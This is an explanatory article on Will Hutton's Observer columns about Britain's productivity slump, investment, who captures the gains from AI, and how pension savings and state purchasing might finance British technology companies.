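# Will Hutton's Observer columns on AI, productivity and British economic growth

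## Who is Will Hutton, and how does he explain Britain's productivity slump?

Will Hutton (born 1950) is a British political economist and journalist who writes a column for The Observer, a Sunday newspaper. For more than thirty years he has argued that Britain invests too little because of its financial system, its rules of company ownership and its state. In recent years he has extended this argument about productivity to artificial intelligence (AI). He thinks AI could do great good, but that Britain will share in the gains only if it owns some of the technology, finances its own companies and has a government willing to direct investment.

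Hutton started out selling shares for a stockbroking firm, took an MBA at the French business school INSEAD, and later spent ten years at the BBC, five of them as economics correspondent for *Newsnight*. His book *The State We're In* (1995) made him widely known. He then edited The Observer from 1996 to 1998, ran the Work Foundation, a research body on employment, from 2000 to 2008, and was principal of Hertford College, Oxford, from 2011 to 2020.

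Hutton's thesis has hardly changed since the 1995 book. He argues that British banks prefer short loans to the long ones that industry needs. The funds that own large companies will sell their shares to a bidder who offers enough, so managers keep dividends high and put off projects that pay back slowly. The state, which concentrates power in Westminster and the Treasury, does little to correct this. His remedy was constitutional reform and "stakeholder capitalism", meaning company law and banking that would commit owners, lenders and staff to a firm for the long term.

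*This Time No Mistakes* (2024) renewed the case for a Labour Party close to power. A reviewer in the New Statesman (2024) wrote that Brexit, the planning system and poor chancellors were all fair explanations of Britain's weak productivity, but that Hutton had part of the deeper one. In the same month, Hutton (2024) told the party's leaders in *Labour’s chance*, an essay for Prospect magazine, that they would inherit an economic crisis and that modest ambition would not be enough.

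The Guardian Media Group sold The Observer to the news company Tortoise Media in 2025, so Hutton's earlier columns are on the Guardian's website and his later ones are on The Observer's own.

### How large is the slump?

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and it has little to do with effort. Prospect's *The Budget downgrade* (2017) gives the example of a builder who is more productive because of a better digger, not faster shovelling. Over time, higher output per hour is the main thing that allows wages to rise.

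The productivity slump is the near-stagnation of British labour productivity since the financial crisis of 2008. It is now unclear how close to stagnation productivity has been, because Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) changed its method in the autumn of 2026. The ONS used to take hours from the Labour Force Survey, which asks people how long they worked. Taylor (2026) explains in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* that this method increasingly overestimated hours and so underestimated output per hour. The new "component approach" starts from people's usual hours, checks them against employers' records, and then adjusts for holidays, sickness and overtime.

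The change is big. Growth in output per hour between 2009 and 2019 goes from 0.7% a year to 1.3%. The Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026), from a think tank that studies living standards, starts the count in 2007 and gets 1.0% a year where the old figure was 0.5%. (The later starting point gives a higher number because it leaves out the fall in productivity during the recession itself.)

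Even so, productivity growth did slow. Martin (2026) puts the earlier trend at 1.9 to 2.1% a year for the whole economy, measured over full business cycles such as those from 1976 to 2006. The economist Julian Jessop (2026), in *Six questions and answers on the new productivity data*, reports that output per hour rose by 15.8% between 2008 and 2024 on the new method and by 8.7% on the old one. At 2% a year it would have risen by about 37%. So output per hour in 2024 was roughly 16% below its old path, compared with 21% on the old figures. The shortfall is smaller than Hutton and everyone else had been writing about, but still very large.

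Output per job, which does not depend on the disputed hours, shows much the same pattern. The ONS's *Component approach to measuring labour productivity, UK* puts its growth at 1.7% a year from 1997 to 2007 and about 1.0% a year from 2009 to 2019. The revision lowered the estimate of hours worked but left output unchanged, and the Resolution Foundation stresses that it does not alter the stagnation of wages and incomes.

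Dating the slowdown to 2008 is also a little too simple. Martin finds that finance and insurance accounted for most of the productivity growth in 2007, and that without them the slowdown would already have been visible in 2006.

Recent figures are better. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was 2.5% higher than a year before and 8.8% above its 2019 average, or about 1.2% growth a year since 2019 (ONS, 2026). It is uncertain whether AI contributed, though Aubrey (2026), in *Is AI observable in the UK productivity statistics?*, sees possible first signs of an effect in the growth of data centres.

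In *Is UK productivity growth low?*, Bank of England economists Piton and Cadamagnani (2026) compare yearly growth in output per hour in Britain and similar countries. Their figures cover the market sector, which leaves out most public services, and those for Britain use the old hours data.

| Period | UK | US | France | Germany | Euro area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
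| 2008–19 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2020–25 | 0.7% | 2.2% | −0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Every country in the comparison slowed after 2008, and on these numbers Britain slowed most. Piton and Cadamagnani expected the new hours data to add about 0.4 percentage points to British productivity growth in 2008–19, which would bring the UK roughly level with France but leave it behind Germany. The ONS, looking at the whole economy, is more positive, ranking British growth since 1997 second in the G7 group of large rich economies, behind the United States. But it advises some caution with such comparisons because countries measure productivity differently. The gap in productivity levels has not changed much. The Resolution Foundation estimates that output per hour is still 10% higher in France and 20% higher in Germany than in Britain, and concludes that Britain's deficit has causes that predate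 the financial crisis.

That conclusion partly suits Hutton, who has never treated 2008 as the beginning of the trouble.

### Where investment enters the sum

Economists split productivity growth into parts with a piece of bookkeeping called growth accounting. In words: growth in output per hour equals capital's share of income times capital deepening, plus the contribution of skills, plus growth in total factor productivity. In symbols:

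Δln(Y/H) = α · Δln(K/H) + (1 − α) · Δln(q) + Δln(A)

Here Y is output, H is hours worked, K is capital (equipment, buildings and software), and q is the average skill of an hour's work. Δln is approximately the yearly percentage change. Capital deepening is growth in K/H, the capital available per hour worked. The weight α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the rest goes to labour. A is total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by capital or by the hours and skill of labour. The ONS does not observe A directly but calculates it as the residual, which is what remains after subtracting everything else.

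Suppose capital's share is one third. If capital per hour grows by 3% in a year, it adds a third of 3%, or 1%, to output per hour. If better skills contribute 0.2% and total factor productivity grows by 0.8%, labour productivity rises by 2%, close to Britain's old trend. If capital per hour stops growing and the other contributions stay the same, labour productivity growth halves to 1%.

So a shortfall in investment could in principle produce a slump about the size of Britain's, but it would have to be severe, because investment affects productivity slowly. In an economy whose capital stock is worth three years' output, investing an extra 3% of GDP for a year makes the stock 1% larger and raises output per hour by about a third of 1%. The effect of weak investment is therefore small after one year but large after thirty. Hutton argues that weak investment has had this cumulative effect in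 Britain. Piton and Cadamagnani cite work by Allas and Zenghelis that similarly links Britain's low level of productivity to weak investment over several decades.

A new technology can raise output through any of the terms. A firm increases its capital per worker when it buys servers and software, and its skill when staff learn to use them well. If the same people with the same equipment get more done because someone has found a better way to organise the work, the gain appears in A. In practice these effects overlap, because new machines often bring better ways of working, and a country that buys few machines may miss those improvements.

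Growth accounting cannot show whether low investment causes weak productivity or results from it. Low investment can hold back productivity, but firms also invest little when they see few projects worth the money, and in that case weak total factor productivity leads to weak investment. Piton and Cadamagnani find that the slowdown across the G7 reflects weak total factor productivity more than weak capital deepening. They attribute it to the end of the computer and internet boom and to fading gains from globalisation, with shrinking manufacturing and then Brexit adding to Britain's slowdown. This doesn't rule out Hutton's explanation, but it makes it harder to attribute the slump to a single root cause.

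### The four-decade investment drought

In an Observer column, Hutton wrote that Britain suffers from an "intensifying four-decade-long investment drought in the public and private sectors", and he called this the root cause of stagnating productivity and living standards. By his account, the drought began around the time of Margaret Thatcher's governments of 1979 to 1990.

He supports the public half of the claim with figures from a paper by the economists Jagjit Chadha and Issam Samiri. He wrote that net public investment averaged 4.5% of GDP between 1949 and 1978, fell to zero under Thatcher, climbed to nearly 3% by 2010 and has since stayed at about 2%. The column dates from about September 2023, judging by its mentions of unusable school buildings and a failure at Nats, the air traffic control company.

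Independent figures support Hutton. Policy@Manchester (2013), a University of Manchester blog, reports that net public investment averaged 4.5% of GDP in the 1970s and 2.1% over the whole period from 1970 to 2010. Without the 1970s, the average is only about 1.3%. Public investment has also been erratic. The Resolution Foundation's *Public investment is too low and too volatile* reports that, since the 1970s, governments have cut it by nearly 20% on average each time they repaired the public finances after a recession.

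The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank that often criticises Hutton, objects that part of the fall is an illusion. Spending on power stations, water mains and gas pipes counted as public investment when the state owned them, and privatisation moved that spending to the private sector. Hutton says that his conclusion holds "even allowing for privatisation", but the institute replies in *If only Will Hutton used even a smidge of logic and knowledge* that his source makes no such allowance. This is a good point about the public figures, so Hutton should not rely on them alone.

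It does not affect total investment, though, because a water main counts once whoever owns it. *Investment in the UK Longer term trends* (2023), from Cambridge's Bennett Institute, compares all fixed investment, including what foreign-owned firms spend in Britain, and finds the UK behind the rest of the G7. Piton and Cadamagnani find the same for business investment since about 2000.

Two facts complicate the charge that this is a peculiarly British failure. First, investment has fallen in most rich countries. The Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu (2022) calculated that six of the G7 economies invested between 22.6% and 24.8% of GDP on average in 1970–89, with Japan far above them at 35%, and that only Canada has kept up its earlier rate in this century. Britain invested the least in a group whose investment was falling. Second, factories need a lot of equipment, and Britain has lost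 more of them than its peers. Once Piton and Cadamagnani leave manufacturing out, British investment comes close to the American and G7 averages. Hutton could reply that short-term finance helped starve British industry, as he has long argued. But then low investment is partly a result of industrial decline, and the root cause comes earlier than he suggests.

The timing is harder for him to explain. If the ONS is right, Britain's output per hour grew faster than that of every G7 country except the United States for most of the forty years in which a lack of investment was supposedly holding it back. Perhaps it would have grown even faster with more capital. But in that case much of the gap with France and Germany must have opened before 1997, and an investment drought that was "intensifying" in the 2020s cannot have caused that part of the gap.

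In its other reply to Hutton, *We'd just like to point out a certain economic detail*, the Adam Smith Institute argues that measured productivity understates how well people live, without taking a position on whether Britain invests enough. Many digital services are free, so their value to users hardly registers in GDP. The institute cites estimates that Google and free email are worth $18,000 a year per person. WhatsApp, in its example, employs engineers and charges nothing, so it enters the statistics as labour without output. The institute says green investment has a similar effect. If a wind farm needs more workers than a gas plant to produce the same electricity, output per hour falls, and the cleaner air is not counted because it has no price.

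The point about free services is right about welfare, since GDP was never meant to measure the pleasure of a free phone call. But it is a weak answer to Hutton, because the French, Germans and Americans have WhatsApp too. It cannot explain why Britain produces less per hour than France. The United States, where much of this free software comes from, has had the fastest measured growth of the four.

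The green argument is weaker. The institute says that creating jobs and reducing productivity "mean exactly the same thing". This is false, because productivity stays the same if jobs and output grow in step. The people who build a wind farm also add to output, because GDP counts the wind farm. A narrower point does hold. Replacing a dirty power station with a clean one adds to capital without adding much to measured output, so total factor productivity looks worse. A country could therefore invest a good deal more, for excellent reasons, and see little of it in output per hour. The institute has found a real gap in Hutton's sentence about the drought, which treats all investment as one quantity.

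Statisticians have found large errors in Britain's productivity figures, but not mainly where the institute was looking. In 2021 the ONS began adjusting for the prices of what firms buy as well as what they sell, which Piton and Cadamagnani say significantly reduced the measured slowdown. The 2026 correction came from counting holidays and shorter working weeks properly.

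## What does Hutton expect from AI, and why does he doubt that markets will spread the gains?

Hutton focuses on how little Britain invests when he writes about the productivity slump, but in his columns on AI he worries more about who will own the technology. Three columns, from 2019, 2023 and 2025, contain most of an argument about why the gains may go to a few people, though he has not set out a full theory of AI and the economy.

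### Machines that pass as people

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research organisation, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible articles from a few words of prompting. OpenAI held the model back because it first wanted to understand how people might use it. In *Machines are not our masters*, Hutton (2019) thought such a system could usefully speed-read articles, summarise them and answer questions about them, and he expected AI to help in medicine and translation too. He also saw risks in disinformation, insurers' use of health data and algorithms in policing.

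Hutton wanted companies to be open about their systems, with a regulator and a new Companies Act to enforce this. He also wanted people to own the data about themselves, and the state to regulate online content quickly. The new Companies Act continues his old campaign for stakeholder capitalism. Data ownership is harder to make work, because one person's search history is worth very little on its own, and a company that needs millions of them can do without anyone who holds out for a better price.

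Hutton also wrote that machines "simply can't" behave indistinguishably from people, which was true in 2019 but is no longer true of short written conversations.

The usual check is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each, played with 126 psychology students and 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. They told some models only to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also gave others a "persona", with instructions to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators guessing at random would pick the machine as the person 50% of the time.

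| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA (a simple chatbot from the 1960s) | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona far more often than they chose the real person, a quick change from 2023. Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) used an easier version of the test, with only one conversation to judge, and GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games while human participants passed in 66%.

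Hutton could object that the models needed instructions on how to behave. Jones and Bergen answer that this makes little difference, since developers could train a model to behave that way by default. A stronger objection would be that the conversations lasted only five minutes and the interrogators mostly made small talk. Only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning, and Jones and Bergen call the experiment a test of humanlikeness rather than intelligence.

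The experiment also does not test Hutton's separate claim that machines lack human feelings and values, since a program can write like a bored nineteen-year-old without being bored. If he was wrong about machines' behaviour, his case for regulation gets stronger, because a machine that passes as a person is a better tool for disinformation. Jones and Bergen warn that whoever controls such "counterfeit people", a phrase they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, will have power over the opinions of those who talk to them.

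### Technology billionaires and voluntary promises

By November 2023 Hutton's main target was the owners of AI technology. Britain had just hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, after which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Elon Musk in public. In a column that the Taipei Times (2023) reprinted, Hutton accused Sunak of fawning. He argued that people now mistake great wealth for insight into the future, so they stop asking hard questions. His other example was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had promised to give his fortune away and had just been convicted of fraud.

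Hutton supported his invective with some economics. He wrote that technology companies' AI models, once the same size as those of universities and governments, were now on average 29 times larger. He called the summit's voluntary code, under which companies would disclose their models to governments, a "baby step". He had some reason to doubt such promises, because Musk had taken X, formerly Twitter, out of the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation that May.

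He also argued that public agencies help create the wealth of technology companies. He wrote that SpaceX and Tesla would not have existed without NASA and DARPA, the US military's research agency. This is convincing for SpaceX, which depended heavily on NASA contracts in its early years. Tesla's best-known public help was a $465m loan from the US Department of Energy, so Hutton named the wrong agencies, but the loan still supports his broader argument. He concluded that taxes on wealth serve the common good much better than philanthropy does.

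Hutton was more hopeful about the technology itself in *AI is a force for good*, published on The Guardian's website in January 2025. He cited an estimate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had saved researchers 400 million years of work, and he expected AI to improve teaching and medical diagnosis. But Donald Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety alarmed him. The order had made AI companies share safety tests of new models with the US government before release and required common testing standards for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks.

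Without these safeguards, Hutton expected more disinformation and hacking, biased algorithms in courts and recruitment, and employers who watch their staff constantly. The repeal removed a legal duty to tell the government about dangers in advance. But Hutton overstated its effect when he wrote that companies in a commercial race "don't have to care" about safety any more, because they still had to consider lawsuits and European law. He wanted British-owned AI companies and regulation that protects the public without blocking innovation.

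On whether American-led automation will raise productivity, he conceded "So it may" and went straight on to jobs.

### Would 300 million people lose their jobs?

Hutton wrote that Goldman Sachs had predicted that 18% of global employment, or 300 million jobs, "could be lost to automation in the near future". The 300 million figure comes from Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023), *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. According to the bank's summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7%*, AI could "expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation", but Goldman's economists did not predict that those jobs would be lost.

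Exposure to automation is the share of a job's tasks that a machine could do. If AI could do 30% of each person's work in an office of ten, the equivalent of three full-time jobs would be exposed, although AI could not do the whole of any one person's job. The exposure figure would be the same whether the manager dismissed three people and rearranged the work or kept all ten and took on more clients.

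Goldman Sachs' US estimates have the same form. About two-thirds of US occupations are exposed to AI to some degree, and AI could replace between a quarter and half of the workload in those occupations. If they are of average size, that is between a sixth and a third of all work. A later Goldman forecast, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, also counts tasks and estimates that AI could automate about 25% of them in advanced economies.

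Hutton also left out Goldman's reassuring view that new jobs have historically made up for those that automation removed, which is reported in a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The potentially large effects of artificial intelligence on economic growth* (2023). His two numbers are also inconsistent as a count of jobs. More than three billion people work, so 300 million jobs would be less than 10% of employment.

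The jobs could still be lost. Goldman's economists made their estimate in March 2023 and said that the effect would depend on how capable AI became and how fast firms adopted it. AI has become far more capable since. New jobs replaced old ones in the past because there was always something that people did better than machines, and that may not remain true. Hutton can reasonably fear large job losses, but he should not present them as Goldman's forecast.

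### Who captures the gains?

Hutton never puts his argument about distribution in one place. Read together, the columns suggest something like this:

1. Advanced AI takes so much money, data and computing power that only a few companies, most of them American, can build it.
2. Those companies own the models and also hold data that members of the public supplied.
3. When AI cuts costs, the owners keep the savings unless something forces them to share.
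4. The public has a claim on part of that money, because public research helped to create it.
5. Companies will not honour the claim voluntarily, so the law has to intervene through regulation, company law, data rights and taxes on wealth.

Hutton mostly takes it for granted that owners will keep the savings, and a lot depends on whether he is right. The growth-accounting symbols make the question more exact. Average pay per hour is roughly

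w = (1 − α) · Y/H

which is labour's share of national income times output per hour. Suppose AI raises capital's share, α, from one third to 40%. Labour's share then falls from 67% to 60%, and output per hour has to rise by about 11% just to keep average pay where it was. If α does not change, the whole 11% reaches pay.

In *Can the fourth industrial revolution solve the productivity problem?*, Tholen and Westwood (2026) give reasons for expecting the bad case. They call productivity growth "positive-sum" when workers share the rewards and "zero-sum" when the owners of capital keep them, though the second label is slightly misleading because total output still grows. They argue that companies have largely stopped sharing the rewards. In the United States, productivity rose by 92.4% between 1979 and 2025, while hourly pay rose by 33.6%. AI now also threatens professionals, whose scarce expertise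 used to protect their pay. Much depends on how firms introduce AI, which is discouraging in Britain because employers cut training spending per employee by 29% between 2011 and 2024.

The American figures support Hutton less than they seem to. Tholen and Westwood point out that wages have become more concentrated at the top, so part of the gap is between high earners and other employees, and taking money from the owners of AI would not close that part.

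Tholen and Westwood also discuss a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, in which an AI assistant helped beginners and less skilled staff most. They see a threat here too, because the software spreads what the best agents know and so makes their skill less scarce. That seems a bit one-sided, since the beginners did get better at their jobs, and whether their pay rises depends on the employer.

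Their best evidence for Hutton's view is historical. Between 1946 and 1974 British productivity grew by 3.7% a year, and workers shared widely in the gains. Tholen and Westwood credit strong unions, collective bargaining and full-employment policy, although such fast growth must also have made sharing easier. To recreate those conditions, they would make firms report how they divide the gains from AI, and would give public money for AI only to firms with workers' representatives on their boards. This is close to stakeholder capitalism. But their paper is a conceptual argument with no new data, so it shows how owners could capture the gains from AI without establishing that they are doing so.

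Evidence on British wages in 2026 is thin. In *AI can fix productivity. But there's a cost* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Mihir Sharma treats slow pay growth in Britain's private sector as a warning to other countries. Overall wages grew slightly faster than expected in the second quarter, but partly because of pay rises in the National Health Service. Output per hour was growing quite fast at the time. Hutton would expect this pattern, but a weak job market or the 2025 rise in employers' national insurance could also explain it. The ONS's revision of hours does not strengthen his case, since it gives no sign that labour's share of income has fallen.

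### The case for competition

Tim Worstall makes the opposite case in the Adam Smith Institute's *But what if AI and the robots do take all our jobs?*. Machines have already taken almost all the jobs in farming, he writes, and people who own neither land nor tractors are much better off because food is so cheap. (He says that 80% of jobs were in the fields when Karl Marx was writing. In Britain it was nearer a fifth.)

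Competition makes this work. Say a solicitor charges £1,000 to handle a house sale and AI cuts her costs by £300. She would like to keep the difference, but a rival with the same software offers £900, another offers £800, and the fee ends up near £700. House buyers then have £300 to spend on something else, which creates work for other people. The solicitor gains little that lasts, even though she owns the firm.

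But if every solicitor has to buy the software from the same company, that company can charge £250 per sale, and the client saves only £50. So the dispute between Hutton and Worstall is largely about how many companies will sell good AI. The $500bn that Hutton mentions for Stargate, an American project to build data centres, suggests that few can afford to compete to build the most advanced AI. However, the first company to develop a capability may not keep it to itself for long. One of the two models that passed Jones and Bergen's test was LLaMa, which its maker, Meta, lets anyone download.

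Worstall also argues that the owners could not take everything, because people who couldn't afford what the machines produce would go on working for one another as they do now. At most, this would stop living standards from falling below today's level, and only if people could still get the land and energy they need. Owners could still take nearly all of the gains. Competition will probably pass much of the benefit to consumers through lower prices, but that won't compensate the people who lose out, such as a translator whose fees have fallen by half.

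### A public share in AI

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wants the public to own part of the gains. Like Hutton, he starts from the public's contribution to private fortunes, but the proposal is Byrne's own. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, which would build on the Sovereign AI Fund that the government already has. The new fund would be permanent and publicly owned, and it would take a share of the profit when public money, infrastructure or data helps a company succeed.

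Electricity is one thing the state has to offer. By July 2026 another 315 data-centre projects had applied for grid connections, and Microsoft has been offered connection dates as late as 2033, so an earlier date is worth a lot of money. In *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (2026), Byrne also lists planning permission, research funding and government contracts.

Byrne thinks sharing the gains from AI would speed up its use. Only a quarter of British businesses were using it in late 2025, and he expects workers to be slow to adopt it if they don't expect to benefit. He cites a King's College London poll in which 65% of the public thought the economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% thought society would share them fairly. The poll shows distrust, but not that distrustful people avoid AI at work or that a dividend would change their minds.

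Others have suggested similar funds. The Labour MP Anna Gelderd (LabourList, 2026) proposes a National Data Wealth Fund that would collect royalties, and sometimes shares, from companies that use public datasets. Her fund avoids the weakness in Hutton's idea of personal data ownership, because the state can bargain over millions of records at once. Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* describes a Citizens' Ownership Fund, to which companies might give some shares in return for access to national computing facilities.

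Britain has few large AI companies to own, which is a problem for all these plans. The New Statesman notes that American politicians can debate a public stake of up to 50% in their leading AI firms, while Britain "can't even begin to have this kind of conversation". The Institute for the Future of Work's *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026) also warns that Britain's position is different and more hazardous. Byrne's plan partly gets round this because Britain can bargain with foreign companies that want a grid connection, but they can build elsewhere if Britain asks for too much. The fund would also have to be very large before households noticed it. A £10bn fund earning 4% a year could pay each person in Britain about £6 a year.

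## What does he say Britain must change to own and finance AI?

Hutton thinks Britain has few large AI companies because it keeps selling its promising ones. He made the case in two 2024 Observer columns, "We've got the talent and the tech" in the spring and "Britain could be a sci-tech superpower" in August, and applied it to AI in January 2025. He wants what amounts to a developmental state, a government that deliberately builds up chosen industries, and he wants the country's pension savings to support it.

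### How a young company ends up with a foreign owner

His account starts with pensions. British pension funds owned over 30% of the shares of companies listed in Britain in the early 1990s and 1.6% by the end of 2022, according to *Selling less of the family silver* (Connell and Reddy, 2024), a paper by an innovation researcher and a law professor at Cambridge. The funds' share fell partly because of a well-meant attempt to make pensions safer. Many schemes had promised a fixed income in retirement, and the rules pushed them towards bonds, whose predictable payments match those promises.

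Hutton argues that having fewer buyers hurt share prices in London. This harms young companies long before they reach the stock market, because an investor who expects to sell at a low price will pay less at the start. The founders then have to sell more of the company to raise the same money.

Suppose a scale-up, a young company that needs large sums to grow, raises £20m in each of three rounds. If investors value it at £80m before each round, it is worth £100m afterwards, so the new investors get 20% and the founders keep four-fifths of their previous stake. If investors value it at £40m before each round, the founders keep only two-thirds of their stake each time.

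| Founders' share | Valued at £80m before each round | Valued at £40m before each round |
|---|---|---|
| After the first £20m | 80% | 67% |
| After the second | 64% | 44% |
| After the third | 51% | 30% |

Founders can refuse to sell the company if they hold 51% of the votes, but usually not if they hold 30%. Connell and Reddy report that the founders of a university spin-out typically have only about 55% after the first funding round, partly because the university takes a share.

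The outside investors often want to sell. A venture capital fund, which buys stakes in young companies, usually lasts 10 to 13 years, and its managers need quick, profitable sales to attract money for the next fund. If they float a company on the stock market, they generally have to keep many of their shares for a while. Selling the whole company suits them better, and since Britain has few large technology companies, the buyer is usually foreign.

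Each sale can also deprive other start-ups of a customer. The chip designer Arm began as a project inside Acorn Computers, a Cambridge firm that needed a faster processor, and Apple became its second customer. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) similarly argues that British AI companies struggle to grow because they lack "anchor customers", whose orders would bring in revenue and prove that the product works.

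The doubtful part of this chain is the claim about share prices. The Tony Blair Institute's *Capital Issues* points out that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, grew ten times faster than London's FTSE 100 over ten years. But technology makes up 27% of the American market and 1% of the FTSE 100, according to MoneyWeek's *How Britain abandoned its technology companies*. The two indexes contain very different companies, so the gap doesn't show that the same company would be valued lower in London. Connell and Reddy call the evidence on this mixed. Foreign investors also buy some of the shares that look cheap, which should push prices back up. City AM's *City sounds alarm on £40bn foreign M&A offensive targeting ‘cheap’ UK firms* describes a wave of foreign takeover bids, though Hutton sees such takeovers as the problem.

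### Would the companies have grown as much in British hands?

Hutton wrote that Britain sold 2,300 growth companies between 2013 and 2023, and that 50 of them could have joined the FTSE 100. Neither number is in Connell and Reddy's paper, which is the best academic support for his argument. The 2,300 figure probably comes from the data provider Beauhurst and the investment manager Charles Stanley. Blackhurst (2024) reported in *Companies are deserting the UK* that they counted 2,306 high-growth companies that went to overseas owners in a decade.

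The figure of 50 is a judgement about what those companies could have become. Most sales are much too small to involve a future giant. In a sample of deals from 2015 to 2019, Hardman & Co found that 80% of the companies sold for less than £500m, while a company needs to be worth several billion to enter the FTSE 100. Still, 50 is about 2% of 2,300, so Hutton could be right.

London Loves Business' *Almost 8,000 high-growth UK companies have exited since 2015* counts all the sales and flotations up to early 2025. Comparing the total with that count suggests that foreign buyers took roughly three in ten, though the periods don't match exactly. A sale isn't a pure loss, because founders and investors who sell often put the money into new companies.

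Hutton's three main examples are DeepMind, Arm and Darktrace, and they support him to different degrees.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, when it was four years old. A Cambridge Faculty of Law notice about Connell and Reddy's paper, *Selling less of the family silver* (2024), calls early sales like this arguably more damaging than the sale of a mature firm like Arm, because they cut off growth in Britain. But DeepMind kept its headquarters in London and later made AlphaFold, Hutton's example of AI doing good. Google funded this work, and DeepMind lost £477m in 2019 alone. It is hard to think of a British investor who would have covered such losses, so an independent DeepMind, though perhaps more British, might have been much smaller.

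Arm doesn't fit the chain, because it grew without venture capital, made profits and had a London listing from 1998 until the Japanese company SoftBank bought it in 2016. Its shareholders simply took a good offer, the kind of behaviour Hutton was already criticising in 1995. Arm is still a Cambridge company, so Britain mainly lost the profit on the shares. SoftBank floated Arm in the United States in 2023 at £40bn, and MoneyWeek reports that the shares have since risen more than sixfold, a gain of over £200bn.

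British savers would have seen little of this even if Arm had stayed in London. With 1.6% of the shares, pension funds would have made about £3bn. So Hutton's proposals for pension funds matter more than where a company lists its shares.

His best example is Darktrace, a cybersecurity company that listed in London in 2021. Three years later its board recommended an offer from the American private equity firm Thoma Bravo, complaining that the share price did not reflect the company's results.

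British ownership would not remove the advantage American companies get from a large home market. Connell and Reddy think an American rival that starts at the same time will almost certainly grow faster and so attract more capital. They also think a sale is probably the best outcome for many young companies. But they found that Cambridge had four home-grown technology companies with at least 1,000 staff in the early 2000s and three in 2021, although the local technology economy was by then several times larger. At least some of the British companies sold to foreign owners would probably have become large employers, but nobody knows how many.

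### Could pension savings pay for it?

Hutton's first remedy is to raise pension contributions, which would give pension funds more to invest but leave workers with less to spend now. The legal minimum for most British employees is 8% of earnings within a set band, including the employer's contribution.

He also wants to merge pension funds. British pension assets total £2.96tn, but King's College London describes the funds as small and scattered. A £100m fund that puts 5% into young companies has £5m to invest, too little to lead one of the £20m rounds in the example above. A £25bn fund would have £1.25bn, enough to employ specialists and spread the risk over many companies.

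The boldest proposal, from the banker Michael Tory, would make pension funds' tax privileges conditional on holding a quarter of their assets in British companies. The funds pay no tax on their investment income and gains. Hutton says the proposal would raise £275bn to £330bn. Peel Hunt's *Turning the page (to a better future for the UK)* describes a version from Tory's firm, Ondra, with a 20% minimum that would raise £300bn. The sum is plausible in scale, at about a tenth of all pension assets.

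But most of this money might never reach a technology company. If the funds spread £300bn across the FTSE 100, only about £3bn would go into technology shares. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous owner, and the company benefits only if a higher share price lets it raise new money on better terms. Hutton's rule would work much better if part of the quarter had to go into new shares or private companies.

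Savers might also lose. The Jeremy Coller Foundation (2024) objects that domestic investment should not take priority over the retirement income of tens of millions of people. If the quarter of a pension invested in Britain earned one percentage point a year less than the rest, someone saving for 40 years would retire with about 6% less. Hutton could answer that British shares are cheap and may outperform others. That may be true, but funds that expected this would presumably buy them without the threat of a tax penalty.

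Hutton also supports a national wealth fund, and wrote that a national pension fund could be worth £3tn by 2075. At a return of 7% a year, the fund would reach that figure with about £6.9bn of new money every year, or some £350bn in total, and compound growth would supply the rest. At 5%, it would need nearly twice as much new money, about £13.6bn a year. But with inflation at 2%, £3tn in 2075 will buy only what £1.1tn buys today.

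The government has since moved some way towards Hutton's position on mergers. Slaughter and May's *Pensions Essentials* (2024) describes a November 2024 consultation on larger default funds, which hold the savings of people who don't choose their own investments. The Pension Schemes Bill of June 2025 set a target size of £25bn for the main workplace funds and included a reserve power to direct some of their investment. Ministers have shown less interest in Tory's idea, and Ropes & Gray's *UK pension megafunds* calls tax "conspicuously absent" from the policy-making.

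### The government as customer and shareholder

Hutton wants public bodies to buy from young British technology companies and take shares in them. The sales could let these companies manage with fewer investors.

The model for the first half of this is America's Small Business Innovation Research programme. Federal agencies pay the whole cost of developing something they need, with about $300,000 for a first phase and $2m for a second if the first goes well. The programme and a smaller related scheme spend over $4bn a year. Britain's imitation spent £112m on 283 contracts in 2022/3. Connell and Reddy would raise this to £500m a year.

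Connell and Reddy would keep share purchases separate from contracts, though. They value contracts mainly because founders get money without giving up any of the company. If the state takes shares every time it buys something, it dilutes the founders just as a venture capitalist would, which is one of Hutton's complaints. But with a public stake, the government could vote with the founders against an unwanted takeover. Connell and Reddy suggest that the government buy such stakes early, when they are cheap.

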